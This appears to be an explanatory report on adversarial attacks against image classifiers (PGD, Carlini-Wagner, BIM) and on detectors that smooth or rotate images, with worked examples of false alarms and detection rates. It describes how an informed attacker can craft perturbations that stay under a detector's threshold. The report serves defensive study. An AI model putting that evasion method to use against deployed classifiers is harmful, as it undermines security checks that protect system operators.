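# Detecting adversarial images by smoothing or rotating them, and the false alarms this causes on clean images

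## Adversarial examples and the test that compares two predictions

An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly altered to make an image classifier mislabel it. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Christian Szegedy and co-workers described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Since then, some researchers have tried to build classifiers that still label altered images correctly. Others leave the classifier unchanged and build a detector, a separate check that tries to recognise altered images before anyone acts on the label.

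Some detectors smooth or rotate each incoming image, run the classifier again on the result, and raise an alarm if the two predictions differ too much. This takes little computation. It catches many attacks because the attacker has fitted a pattern of tiny pixel changes to one exact image, and smoothing or rotating that image tends to spoil the pattern. But the classifier sometimes depends on fine detail in ordinary photographs, so the same operation also changes its prediction on some clean images, causing false alarms.

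### What a classifier outputs

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is, for a computer, a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel. An image classifier is a function, nowadays almost always a neural network, that takes such a list $x$ and returns one number for each class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes a vector $Z(x)$ of logits, raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. A last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

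$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Here $F(x)_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the top label, and its probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a toy classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and its logits for a photograph are 4.57, 0.69 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so the top label is "cat". Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between the logits. If one class's logit is $g$ higher than another's, that class is $e^g$ times as probable.

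High confidence does not guarantee a correct label. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which did much to establish transformation detectors, used three classifiers on three standard image collections. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the classifier labelled 99.43% of the test images correctly, with a mean confidence of 99.39%. On CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), the figures were 94.84% and 92.15%. On ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), a small network of the kind used on mobile phones was right 68.36% of the time, with a mean confidence of 75.48%. Nearly a third of those photographs got a wrong label without any attack. They still count as clean images, because "clean" means only that no attacker has altered the image, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

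### How large is a small change?

The attacker begins with an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to get the adversarial example $x' = x + \delta$. The attacker wants one particular wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted one. Attackers mostly find $\delta$ with the same method engineers use to train the network. Training requires the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the network's weights, and the same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the pixels. From this the attacker can work out whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the error. Ian Goodfellow and co-workers attributed the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of these networks, which allows thousands of changes, each too small to see, to shift the logits in the same direction and add up. In one extreme case,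 Carlini and Wagner got an ImageNet classifier to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which amounts to one brightness level in 256.

"Small" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses three. All of them apply to the list of pixel changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$.

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. A limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than the limit.
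- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change at all, however large each change is.

The three norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Shifting all 784 pixels of a grey digit by 0.01 gives a perturbation of 0.01 in $L_\infty$, 0.28 in $L_2$ and 784 in $L_0$. Changing one pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms perfectly measures what people notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an $L_\infty$ limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

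### Two attacks that stop in different places

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and makes the error as large as it can within that budget. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack of its kind. One step reads:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(s)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(s)}$ is the image after $s$ steps, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so it rises from 0.03 to 3.5 when that probability falls from 0.97 to 0.03. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same step size $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises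 the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and in practice also any that has left the range from 0 to 1. The gradient is computed at the current image $x^{(s)}$, as in the formula printed in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). The formula in Mądry and colleagues' paper has the original $x$ there instead, which taken literally would repeat the same step every time.

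PGD starts from a random point inside the allowed range. The older basic iterative method, BIM, takes the same steps but starts from the original image (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021, in their review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*). On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and took 7 steps of 2 levels, or 20 steps for their hardest test. To test how much the random start matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 different points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

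The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It requires a wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. In its most common form, which measures size by $L_2$, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\Big)$$

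where $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty with weight $c$. Inside it, $\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i$ is the highest logit among all the other classes, so the difference is positive for as long as some other class beats the target, and negative once the target is ahead. The penalty stops falling when the target leads by $\kappa$, the confidence margin. From then on the attacker gains nothing by making the wrong label more certain, and the only way left to lower the total is to shrink the perturbation.

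With $\kappa = 0$, Carlini and Wagner's default, the adversarial image lies just across the boundary between two labels, and the classifier assigns them almost equal probabilities. With $\kappa = 3$, the wrong label must be at least $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as any other.

The constant $c$ needs tuning for each image. If it is too small, the image keeps its original label, and if it is too large, the search moves straight to the wrong label without keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner run 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round. Of the seven versions of the penalty they tried, the best needed about a third as much perturbation as the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss that PGD usually maximizes.

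*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls the goal of Carlini-Wagner-type attacks the "minimal perturbation" and the goal of PGD-type attacks the "most-adversarial" example. PGD doesn't stop once the label has changed, but keeps raising the loss until the steps run out. Measurements by Xu, Evans and Qi on ImageNet, with 100 starting images per attack, show how this affects the result.

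| Attack on ImageNet | Mean confidence in the wrong label | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.71% | 0.004 | 1.406 | 98.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ version | 76.25% | 0.019 | 0.666 | 32.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ version | 91.78% | 0.898 | 6.825 | 0.3% |

The two Carlini-Wagner rows are for attacks that target the next class in the list. Each attack keeps the quantity it controls small and doesn't limit the others. BIM changes nearly every pixel by about one brightness level and leaves the classifier almost certain of the wrong label. The $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner makes a perturbation half as long and leaves the classifier much less certain, even though the experimenters had tuned the attacks' settings to produce confident mistakes. The $L_0$ version changes about 150 of the 50,000 pixels, but some of them go almost from black to white.

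When a detector slightly disturbs an adversarial example that has only just crossed a boundary, the predicted label may well return to the original. An example deep inside the wrong region is likely to need a larger disturbance, which is also more likely to change the predicted labels of clean images.

### The detector, step by step

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a baseline design that the smoothing and rotation detectors share. The version below uses the L1 score of Xu, Evans and Qi.

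1. Run the classifier on the incoming image $x$ and keep the whole vector of probabilities $F(x)$.
2. Make a transformed copy $T(x)$, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or by turning the image a few degrees.
3. Run the same classifier on the copy to get $F(T(x))$.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two vectors, class by class. The sum is the disagreement score:

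$$d(x) = \sum_i \big| F(x)_i - F(T(x))_i \big|$$

5. Compare the score with a threshold. Above the threshold, raise an alarm; otherwise pass on the label of the original image.

The score runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for predictions with no class in common. It is 2, for instance, when the classifier is certain of "cat" on the image and certain of "dog" on the copy. Because both vectors add up to 1, any probability that moves between classes adds to the score twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Half the score is therefore the amount of probability that has moved.

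Three cases show how the test can succeed or fail. All three pictures show a cat, and the classes are again cat, dog and fox. The threshold is 1.14, rounded from the 1.1402 that Xu, Evans and Qi used in their CIFAR-10 detector. They set it so that at most 5% of the clean images in their training half exceeded it. Their detector took the highest score from three transformations, but one is enough here.

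| Image | Prediction on the image | Prediction on the transformed copy | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.14 | Passes |
| Adversarial | (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) | (0.80, 0.17, 0.03) | 1.56 | Alarm |
| Clean | (0.85, 0.13, 0.02) | (0.20, 0.78, 0.02) | 1.30 | False alarm |

In the first row, the differences are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to a score of 0.14. The transformation has only made the classifier slightly less sure. In the second row, the attacker had raised the probability of "dog" to 0.95, and the transformation has reversed most of that increase. The differences are 0.77, 0.78 and 0.01, so the score is 1.56, well over the threshold. The third picture is an ordinary photograph of a cat. Perhaps the classifier distinguished it from a dog by its whiskers or the texture of its fur, and smoothing has removed those details.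 The probability of "cat" drops by 0.65, that of "dog" rises by 0.65, and the score is 1.30.

The detector uses only the two vectors, and in both the second and third rows they show a confident prediction that changes substantially after the transformation. A threshold of 1.4 would separate these two images, but it would also miss any adversarial example that scored 1.3. Xu, Evans and Qi plotted the scores on their three datasets and found a peak near 0 for clean images and another near 2 for adversarial ones. Between the peaks, a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

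An attack can also escape detection because it is weak. Suppose a Carlini-Wagner attack with no confidence margin leaves the picture at (0.48, 0.50, 0.02), so that the classifier only just labels it "dog". Even if the transformation restores the right label with complete certainty, (1, 0, 0), the score is only 1.04. That corresponds to moving 0.52 of the probability, and an alarm requires 0.57. Xu, Evans and Qi tuned their attacks towards high confidence because, they argued, a defender could easily reject unconfident predictions anyway. That is plausible on MNIST, where confidence on clean images averages over 99%, but less so for their ImageNet classifier, which averages 75% on clean photographs.

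A good transformation must therefore change the prediction a great deal on adversarial examples but leave it unchanged on clean images, as Liu and colleagues put it. The scheme is appealing because the rest of it is simple. The classifier needs no changes or retraining, and Xu, Evans and Qi set their threshold from clean images alone, so the defender doesn't need to guess which attack will be used. Each transformation requires one more pass through the classifier.

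### Label changes and false alarms

A transformation can harm clean images in two ways, and they need separate counts.

A label change occurs when the classifier's top label on the transformed copy differs from its top label on the original. If the original label was right, the copy's label is wrong. This lowers accuracy only in a system that reports the copy's label as its answer, such as a defence that cleans up every input before classifying it. Xu, Evans and Qi found that a median filter with a two-by-two-pixel window reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%. A transformation detector avoids this loss because it reports the original's label and uses the copy only for comparison.

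The detector itself causes false alarms, which are alarms on clean images. The system then delays or rejects an image that it would very likely have labelled correctly. Xu, Evans and Qi's detector for CIFAR-10, which includes the same median filter, flagged 4.93% of clean images. This rate happens to be close to the accuracy loss of about 5.5 percentage points, but the two measure different things, and neither can be calculated from the other.

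Label changes and alarms do not always coincide. If the prediction goes from (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), the top label changes from "cat" to "dog", but the score is only 0.16 and the detector raises no alarm. If it goes from (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the label is "cat" both times, but the score of 1.18 triggers an alarm. Label changes and alarms always coincide only in a detector that ignores the probabilities and compares the two top labels, such as the Feature-Filter that Liu and colleagues describe.

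Two rates summarize a detector's performance. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. This includes clean images that the classifier mislabels, since no attacker altered them. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it flags. Neither rate includes failed attempts, which are altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. Xu, Evans and Qi report these separately, because flagging one warns the operator that someone is attempting an attack. On CIFAR-10, their detector flagged 22% of failed attempts.

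### Where the test came from

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and co-workers tried to repair adversarial images with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. According to Xu, Evans and Qi, even a very low quality setting undid at most 30% of the successful attacks. In 2017 several groups began comparing predictions instead of repairing the image. Xu, Evans and Qi used fixed operations, smoothing the image and reducing the number of colour levels. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) proposed a noise-reducing detector that can be added to an existing classifier without modifying it. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen's MagNet replaced the fixed filter with a trained network. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation* (Tian, Yang and Cai, 2018) added rotation and shifting, based on the observation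 that normal images mostly keep their labels when rotated or shifted slightly, while adversarial ones often do not.

The smoothing in these detectors is spatial smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a median or average of the pixels around it or of similar patches. Randomised smoothing is a different defence, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label the classifier gives most often.

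### Attackers who know about the detector and attackers who do not

Every detection rate depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier and, separately, about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues classify attackers on both counts. An attacker may have the classifier's full design and weights (a "white box" attack) without knowing that a detector is in use. They call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary, and this report uses the term "uninformed attacker". PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack as given above are uninformed attacks, since neither formula contains the transformation or the score. An informed attacker knows the detector and builds the image to pass it. Aldahdooh and colleagues also include an attacker in between, who knows the type of detector but has to estimate its details.

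The informed attacker faces a harder problem. The perturbation must produce a wrong label, and it must also keep the disagreement score under the threshold:

$$\text{top label of } F(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x+\delta) \leq 1.14$$

The second condition can be met even if the wrong label does not survive the transformation. If the prediction is (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) on the altered image and (0.55, 0.42, 0.03) on the transformed copy, the copy has gone back to "cat", but the score of 1.06 is below the threshold and the image passes as a "dog". The attacker needs only part of the alteration's effect to survive the smoothing or rotation. That part shrinks as the threshold rises, so a defender who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms on clean images also makes the informed attacker's task easier.

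## Detecting attacks by smoothing the image

Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack change each pixel separately in whichever direction helps the attack, so their perturbations mostly vary from one pixel to the next. Averaging over a few pixels cancels many of these small changes, while a cat or a car covers far more pixels and stays recognisable. The filter determines how much of the perturbation cancels and how much detail the photograph loses.

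### Four smoothing filters

The median filter slides a small square window over the image. At each position it replaces one pixel, usually the centre one, with the median of all the values in the window, which is the middle value once they are in order. Suppose an attacker has raised the centre pixel of this 3x3 window from 0.44 to 0.98:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.45 & 0.44 \\ 0.43 & 0.98 & 0.46 \\ 0.41 & 0.44 & 0.47 \end{pmatrix}$$

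In order, the nine values are 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.98. The fifth is 0.44, so the filter restores the pixel's original value. The result would be the same if the attacker had raised the pixel to 0.60 or 1.00, because the median does not depend on how far an outlier is above the middle value. The filter does not protect the image in this way when every pixel changes slightly. If the attacker lowers all nine values by 0.05, the median also falls by 0.05.

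The mean filter takes the average of the window, here 4.50 / 9 = 0.50. It shrinks the attacker's change from 0.54 to 0.06, but it also changes each of the eight neighbours by 0.06, because their windows contain the altered pixel.

The Gaussian filter is a weighted average in which near pixels count for more than distant ones. A pixel $u$ columns and $v$ rows from the centre gets a weight proportional to

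$$e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$, measured in pixels, sets how far the blur reaches. With $\sigma = 1$ and the same window, the centre gets a weight of 0.20, each side neighbour 0.12 and each corner 0.08. The result is 0.55, so about a fifth of the attacker's change remains in that pixel.

Median filters keep straight edges sharp, unlike the two averaging filters. Where a dark area meets a light one, six of the nine pixels in a 3x3 window lie on the same side as the centre, so the centre keeps its value. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels, so the filter erases it.

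The window that Xu and colleagues found most useful on colour images measures 2x2 pixels, with the pixel to be replaced at the lower right. At the border, they fill the window by mirroring pixels from inside the image. Four values have no single median, so they take the larger of the middle two. As a result, a dark line one pixel wide on a light background disappears, while a light line on a dark background widens to two pixels. MNIST digits are light strokes on black, which may be part of why this filter does them so little harm.

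Non-local means looks further afield. It takes a small patch of the image, searches a larger area for patches that resemble it, and replaces the patch with a weighted average of them. In the notation of the slides that Xu and colleagues presented,

$$p' = \sum_i w(p, q_i)\, q_i$$

where $p$ is the patch, the $q_i$ are the patches in the search area, and the weight $w$ is larger for patches that look more like $p$. Random noise differs from patch to patch and cancels in the average. An edge stays fairly sharp because the filter averages it mostly with other pieces of similar edge. Three numbers describe the filter: "11-3-4" means a search area of 11x11 pixels, patches of 3x3 and a filter strength of 4. Xu and colleagues did not use it on MNIST, because a handwritten digit offers few similar patches to average.

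### A classifier with four pixels

A small example shows why smoothing undoes some attacks but not others, and why it changes the labels of some clean images. The image has four pixels in a row, and the classifier has the weights (1.5, -0.5, 1.5, -0.5). The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and gives the label A if the sum exceeds 1.0 and B otherwise. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, except for the last pixel, which uses its left-hand neighbour instead.

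| Image | Pixels | Sum and label | Smoothed pixels | Sum and label after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, even | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.2, A | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.2, A |
| The even image under a fine-grained attack | (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.8, B | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.2, A |
| Clean, striped | (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | 1.9, A | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.9, B |
| The even image under a uniform shift of -0.15 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.9, B | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.9, B |

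The fine-grained attack lowers the pixels with large weights and raises the others by the same amount. Smoothing cancels these changes and restores the original image, so the label changes back to A, which is the detector's evidence of an attack.

The striped image is clean, and the classifier labels it with more confidence than the even one. But more than half of its sum comes from the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Smoothing removes that contrast, which lowers the sum from 1.9 to 0.9 and changes the label. A detector that compares the labels before and after smoothing would raise a false alarm. It would also miss the uniform shift, because smoothing doesn't change an image that is already even. After smoothing, the striped clean image and the shifted adversarial image have the same four pixel values.

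A little algebra makes the reason plain. Write each pair of neighbours as $m + h$ and $m - h$, where $m$ is their average brightness and $h$ is half the contrast between them. For an image made of two identical pairs, the sum is

$$2(1.5(m+h) - 0.5(m-h)) = 2m + 4h.$$

Smoothing sets $h$ to zero and leaves $m$ unchanged. This removes any part of the decision that depends on $h$, whether an attacker added the content of $h$ or it was in the original photograph.

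Attackers tend to use fine patterns against such a classifier because its formula counts contrast twice as much as brightness. To lower the even image's sum from 1.2 to 1.0, an attacker has to change every pixel by 0.1 in a uniform shift but only by 0.05 in an alternating pattern. An attacker who wants the smallest change will therefore choose the alternating pattern, which is the kind of change that smoothing removes best. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks resemble this classifier.

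### The feature squeezing study

Xu and colleagues presented their study at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2018. They call their filters "feature squeezers" because each filter maps many different images to the same image, which leaves the attacker fewer useful changes to make.

The three classifiers were a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. All were convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. From each dataset, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly and ran up to eleven uninformed attacks on each image.

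Besides BIM and the three versions of Carlini-Wagner, the experimenters ran three other attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that uses the whole permitted budget. DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as flat and moves the image across the nearest one. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) makes large changes to the few pixels that matter most for the target label. For BIM, FGSM and DeepFool, any wrong label counted as a success. The experimenters ran each of the other attacks twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class that the classifier rated least likely. They then rounded all pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so that no attack depended on changes too fine to store.

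Half of the clean and adversarial images were used to set up the detector and the other half to test it, so each detection rate is based on about 50 images or fewer. A measured rate of 55% on 50 images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a detector with a measured rate of 100% could still miss a few images in a larger sample.

The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that a detector using only the 2x2 median filter caught. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the next class and the second for attacks targeting the least likely class.

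| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepFool | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 97.9%, 100% | 89.4%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 98.1%, 100% | 95.8%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 83.7%, 88.5% | not run |
| All attacks | 83.6% | 81.6% |

The rates in the last row depend on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven CIFAR-10 columns and six of the nine ImageNet columns are for Carlini-Wagner attacks, which this filter catches best. A defender who mostly faces BIM or PGD should expect rates closer to those in the second row.

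The median filter's success against the $L_0$ attacks is consistent with the worked example above. These attacks change a few scattered pixels a great deal, the same pattern as salt-and-pepper noise, which median filters are normally used to remove. Non-local means does badly against them. On CIFAR-10, the 11-3-4 filter caught only 25.0% and 23.2% of the $L_0$ examples, but 93.6% and 100% of the $L_2$ ones. A patch with one extreme pixel resembles few other patches, so the weighted average consists largely of the patch itself, including the altered pixel.

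### The loss of accuracy on clean images

Xu and colleagues also measured how accurately the classifiers label clean images after smoothing.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | 94.84% | 69.70% |
| Median, 2x2 | 99.28% | 89.29% | 65.40% |
| Median, 3x3 | 98.95% | not reported | 62.10% |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | not run | 91.18% | 65.40% |

(The paper's summary of the three networks also lists 68.36% for the unfiltered ImageNet classifier.) Smoothing barely lowers accuracy on the digits, because they consist of a few thick strokes and the classifier rarely needs finer detail. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32x32 pixels, so an animal's eye or a car's wheel may be two or three pixels wide, and the 2x2 filter lowers accuracy by 5.55 percentage points. Non-local means lowers it by 3.66 points, which is consistent with its better treatment of edges, but the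 two filters perform equally well on ImageNet.

These accuracy losses are net figures. Any wrong label that smoothing corrects offsets a loss elsewhere, and a change from one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy. So at least 5.55% of the clean CIFAR-10 images changed labels under the 2x2 filter, and the true share is probably higher.

The harm also depends on the classifier. In a short note that preceded the main study, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a weaker CIFAR-10 network, with an accuracy of 78.3% on the first 1,000 test images. The 2x2 median filter lowered this to 73.0%, about the same loss as with the stronger DenseNet. As a detector, however, the filter raised false alarms on 20.27% of clean images while catching 95.27% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. Part of this is due to the threshold, which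 they chose for the highest overall accuracy without a limit on false alarms. But the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also poor, at 0.871 against 0.995 on MNIST. The AUC is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image. They attribute the poor results to the network, whose predictions were unstable on many ordinary images. When a classifier is unsure of an image, the small change made by smoothing can be enough to alter its prediction.

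### Why the filter catches Carlini-Wagner examples and misses many from BIM

A median filter catches nearly all Carlini-Wagner examples but only half of BIM's, even though the Carlini-Wagner attack is more sophisticated and usually takes far longer to run. This surprised Xu and colleagues. They suspect that the filters are better suited to small perturbations, and that FGSM and BIM make larger ones. In their earlier note, they had similarly argued that Carlini-Wagner examples are so easy to undo because the attack changes as little of the image as possible.

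The four-pixel classifier shows how this could work. The smallest perturbation in $L_2$ that brings the even image down to a sum of 1.0 is (-0.06, +0.02, -0.06, +0.02), which lowers the sum by 0.20. Smoothing averages the perturbation to -0.02 on every pixel, which lowers the sum by only 0.04, one fifth as much. The smoothed copy therefore scores 1.16 and gets the label A again. If the attacker makes the perturbation six times as large, the pixels become (0.24, 0.72, 0.24, 0.72) and the sum falls to 0. Smoothing still leaves one fifth of the effect, which is now 0.24, so the smoothed copy scores 0.96. Both the attacked image and its smoothed copy get the label B, so the detector finds no disagreement.

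An attack that makes the smallest change needed to fool the model fails when a filter removes most of that change. If an attack instead makes a larger change, up to a fixed limit, enough of it may remain after filtering to fool the model. This reasoning applies to PGD as well as BIM.

Xu and colleagues' measurements only partly support this. The table lists their CIFAR-10 attacks in order of $L_2$ size. The fifth column gives the share of all attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly after the 2x2 median filter, including the 8% of BIM images and 15% of FGSM images that had never fooled it.

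| Attack on CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Mean confidence in the prediction | Right label after smoothing | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.235 | 0.028 | 73.45% | 83% | 71.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$, next class | 0.288 | 0.034 | 97.90% | 87% | 97.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$, least likely | 0.358 | 0.042 | 97.35% | 83% | 100% |
| BIM | 0.368 | 0.008 | 95.29% | 56% | 55.0% |
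| Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$, next class | 0.446 | 0.012 | 98.22% | 84% | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$, least likely | 0.527 | 0.014 | 97.79% | 86% | 100% |
| FGSM | 0.863 | 0.016 | 84.85% | 38% | 18.8% |

FGSM fits the conjecture well, since it makes by far the longest perturbation and the filter does worst against it. BIM doesn't fit, because both $L_\infty$ versions of Carlini-Wagner make larger perturbations by either measure, yet the detector catches nearly all of them. The same happens on ImageNet, where the detector catches 100% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ attack targeting the least likely class, with an $L_2$ size of 1.909, but only 42.2% of those from BIM, with an $L_2$ size of 1.406. Size alone therefore cannot explain the detection rates. Confidence doesn't explain them on CIFAR-10 either, since the classifier is slightly more confident in the Carlini-Wagner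 examples than in those from BIM.

The conjecture leaves out the attacks' targets. BIM and FGSM accepted any wrong label, so they may often have turned a cat into a dog, and the classifier can mistake a smoothed cat for a dog even without an attack. An attack that has to turn a cat into a ship needs a more contrived pattern, and the label "ship" is less likely to remain after smoothing. Consistent with this, for every Carlini-Wagner version on the two colour datasets, the detector caught more of the examples aimed at the least likely class than of those aimed at the other target, although their perturbations were larger.

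But two other results count against it. DeepFool is also untargeted, yet the filter restored the right label on 83% of its images, as often as for Carlini-Wagner. The detection rate is lower for DeepFool because the attack leaves the classifier only 73% confident, so smoothing can shift less probability. In their earlier note, Xu and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 with and without a target. After smoothing, the classifier was right on 67.2% of the targeted $L_2$ examples and 68.2% of the untargeted ones. Those runs used the attack's default settings, without a confidence margin, so they are weak evidence about examples deeper inside the wrong region.

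The stopping rule seems the better explanation. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, and Carlini-Wagner stops pushing once the wrong label has its set lead, however large the perturbation. BIM keeps raising the loss until its last step, so its perturbation can be smaller and still go much further beyond what was necessary, as in the enlarged four-pixel attack. Mean confidence measures this excess poorly because probabilities level off near 1. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the logits gives 99.3% confidence, and a lead of 20 gives practically 100%. The lead itself would be a better measure, in an experiment that gave both attacks the same target and budget. Xu and colleagues call the low detection rates an important subject for future research.

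### Why a wider window can catch fewer attacks

On CIFAR-10, a stronger filter detected fewer attacks. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the median filter from 2x2 to 3x3, the detection rate for successful adversarial examples fell from 83.6% to 48.6%. For BIM examples, it fell from 55.0% to 25.0%.

This happens because the 3x3 filter changes the predictions on more clean images, and by larger amounts, so the defender has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms on the training images at or below 5%. A threshold of 1.13 was enough for the 2x2 filter, which means that smoothing must move 56% of the probability from some classes to others to set off an alarm. The 3x3 filter needed a threshold of 1.94, close to the maximum of 2, so smoothing must move 97% of the probability.

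Few attacks cause such a complete reversal. If the classifier assigns 73% probability to the wrong label and most of the rest to the right one, as is likely after DeepFool, even smoothing that fully restores the right label moves only about three quarters of the probability. The detection rate for DeepFool fell from 71.7% to 3.8%. For the JSMA attack on the next class, where the mean confidence was 43%, it fell from 83.7% to 4.1%. Detection of the Carlini-Wagner examples fell less because the classifier was nearly certain of the wrong label, but the rate for the $L_2$ version aimed at the next class still dropped to 68.1%.

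On ImageNet, the wider 3x3 filter undid more of the larger perturbations than the 2x2 filter. It restored the right label on 41% of the BIM images, against 28% for the 2x2 filter, and on 33% of the FGSM images, against 22%. But the threshold also rose from 1.15 to 1.66, so the detection rate for BIM rose only from 42.2% to 44.4%, and the rate for FGSM fell from 35.8% to 26.4%. Over all attacks, detection fell from 81.6% to 74.9%.

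The loss is probably smaller on ImageNet because its images are larger. A three-pixel window spans 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, but just over 1% of the width of an ImageNet photograph at the 224 pixels that this network takes. Smoothing that removes the texture of fur from the photograph can remove an entire ear from the smaller picture.

Stronger smoothing can sometimes raise detection. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of the non-local means filter from 2 to 4, with an 11x11 search area, overall detection rose from 48.4% to 55.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.8% to 74.7% on ImageNet. The weaker setting evidently left too much of the attack in place. A defender therefore has to try several strengths on the actual classifier, with a new threshold for each.

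### Results on more recent networks

All the detection rates above come from networks of the same generation as DenseNet and MobileNet, which were in use by 2017. Much current work instead uses vision transformers. These cut the image into square patches, often 16x16 pixels, and combine information from all patches at every layer, so they don't depend on small neighbourhoods the way a convolutional network does. A filter tuned on one design may not suit the other.

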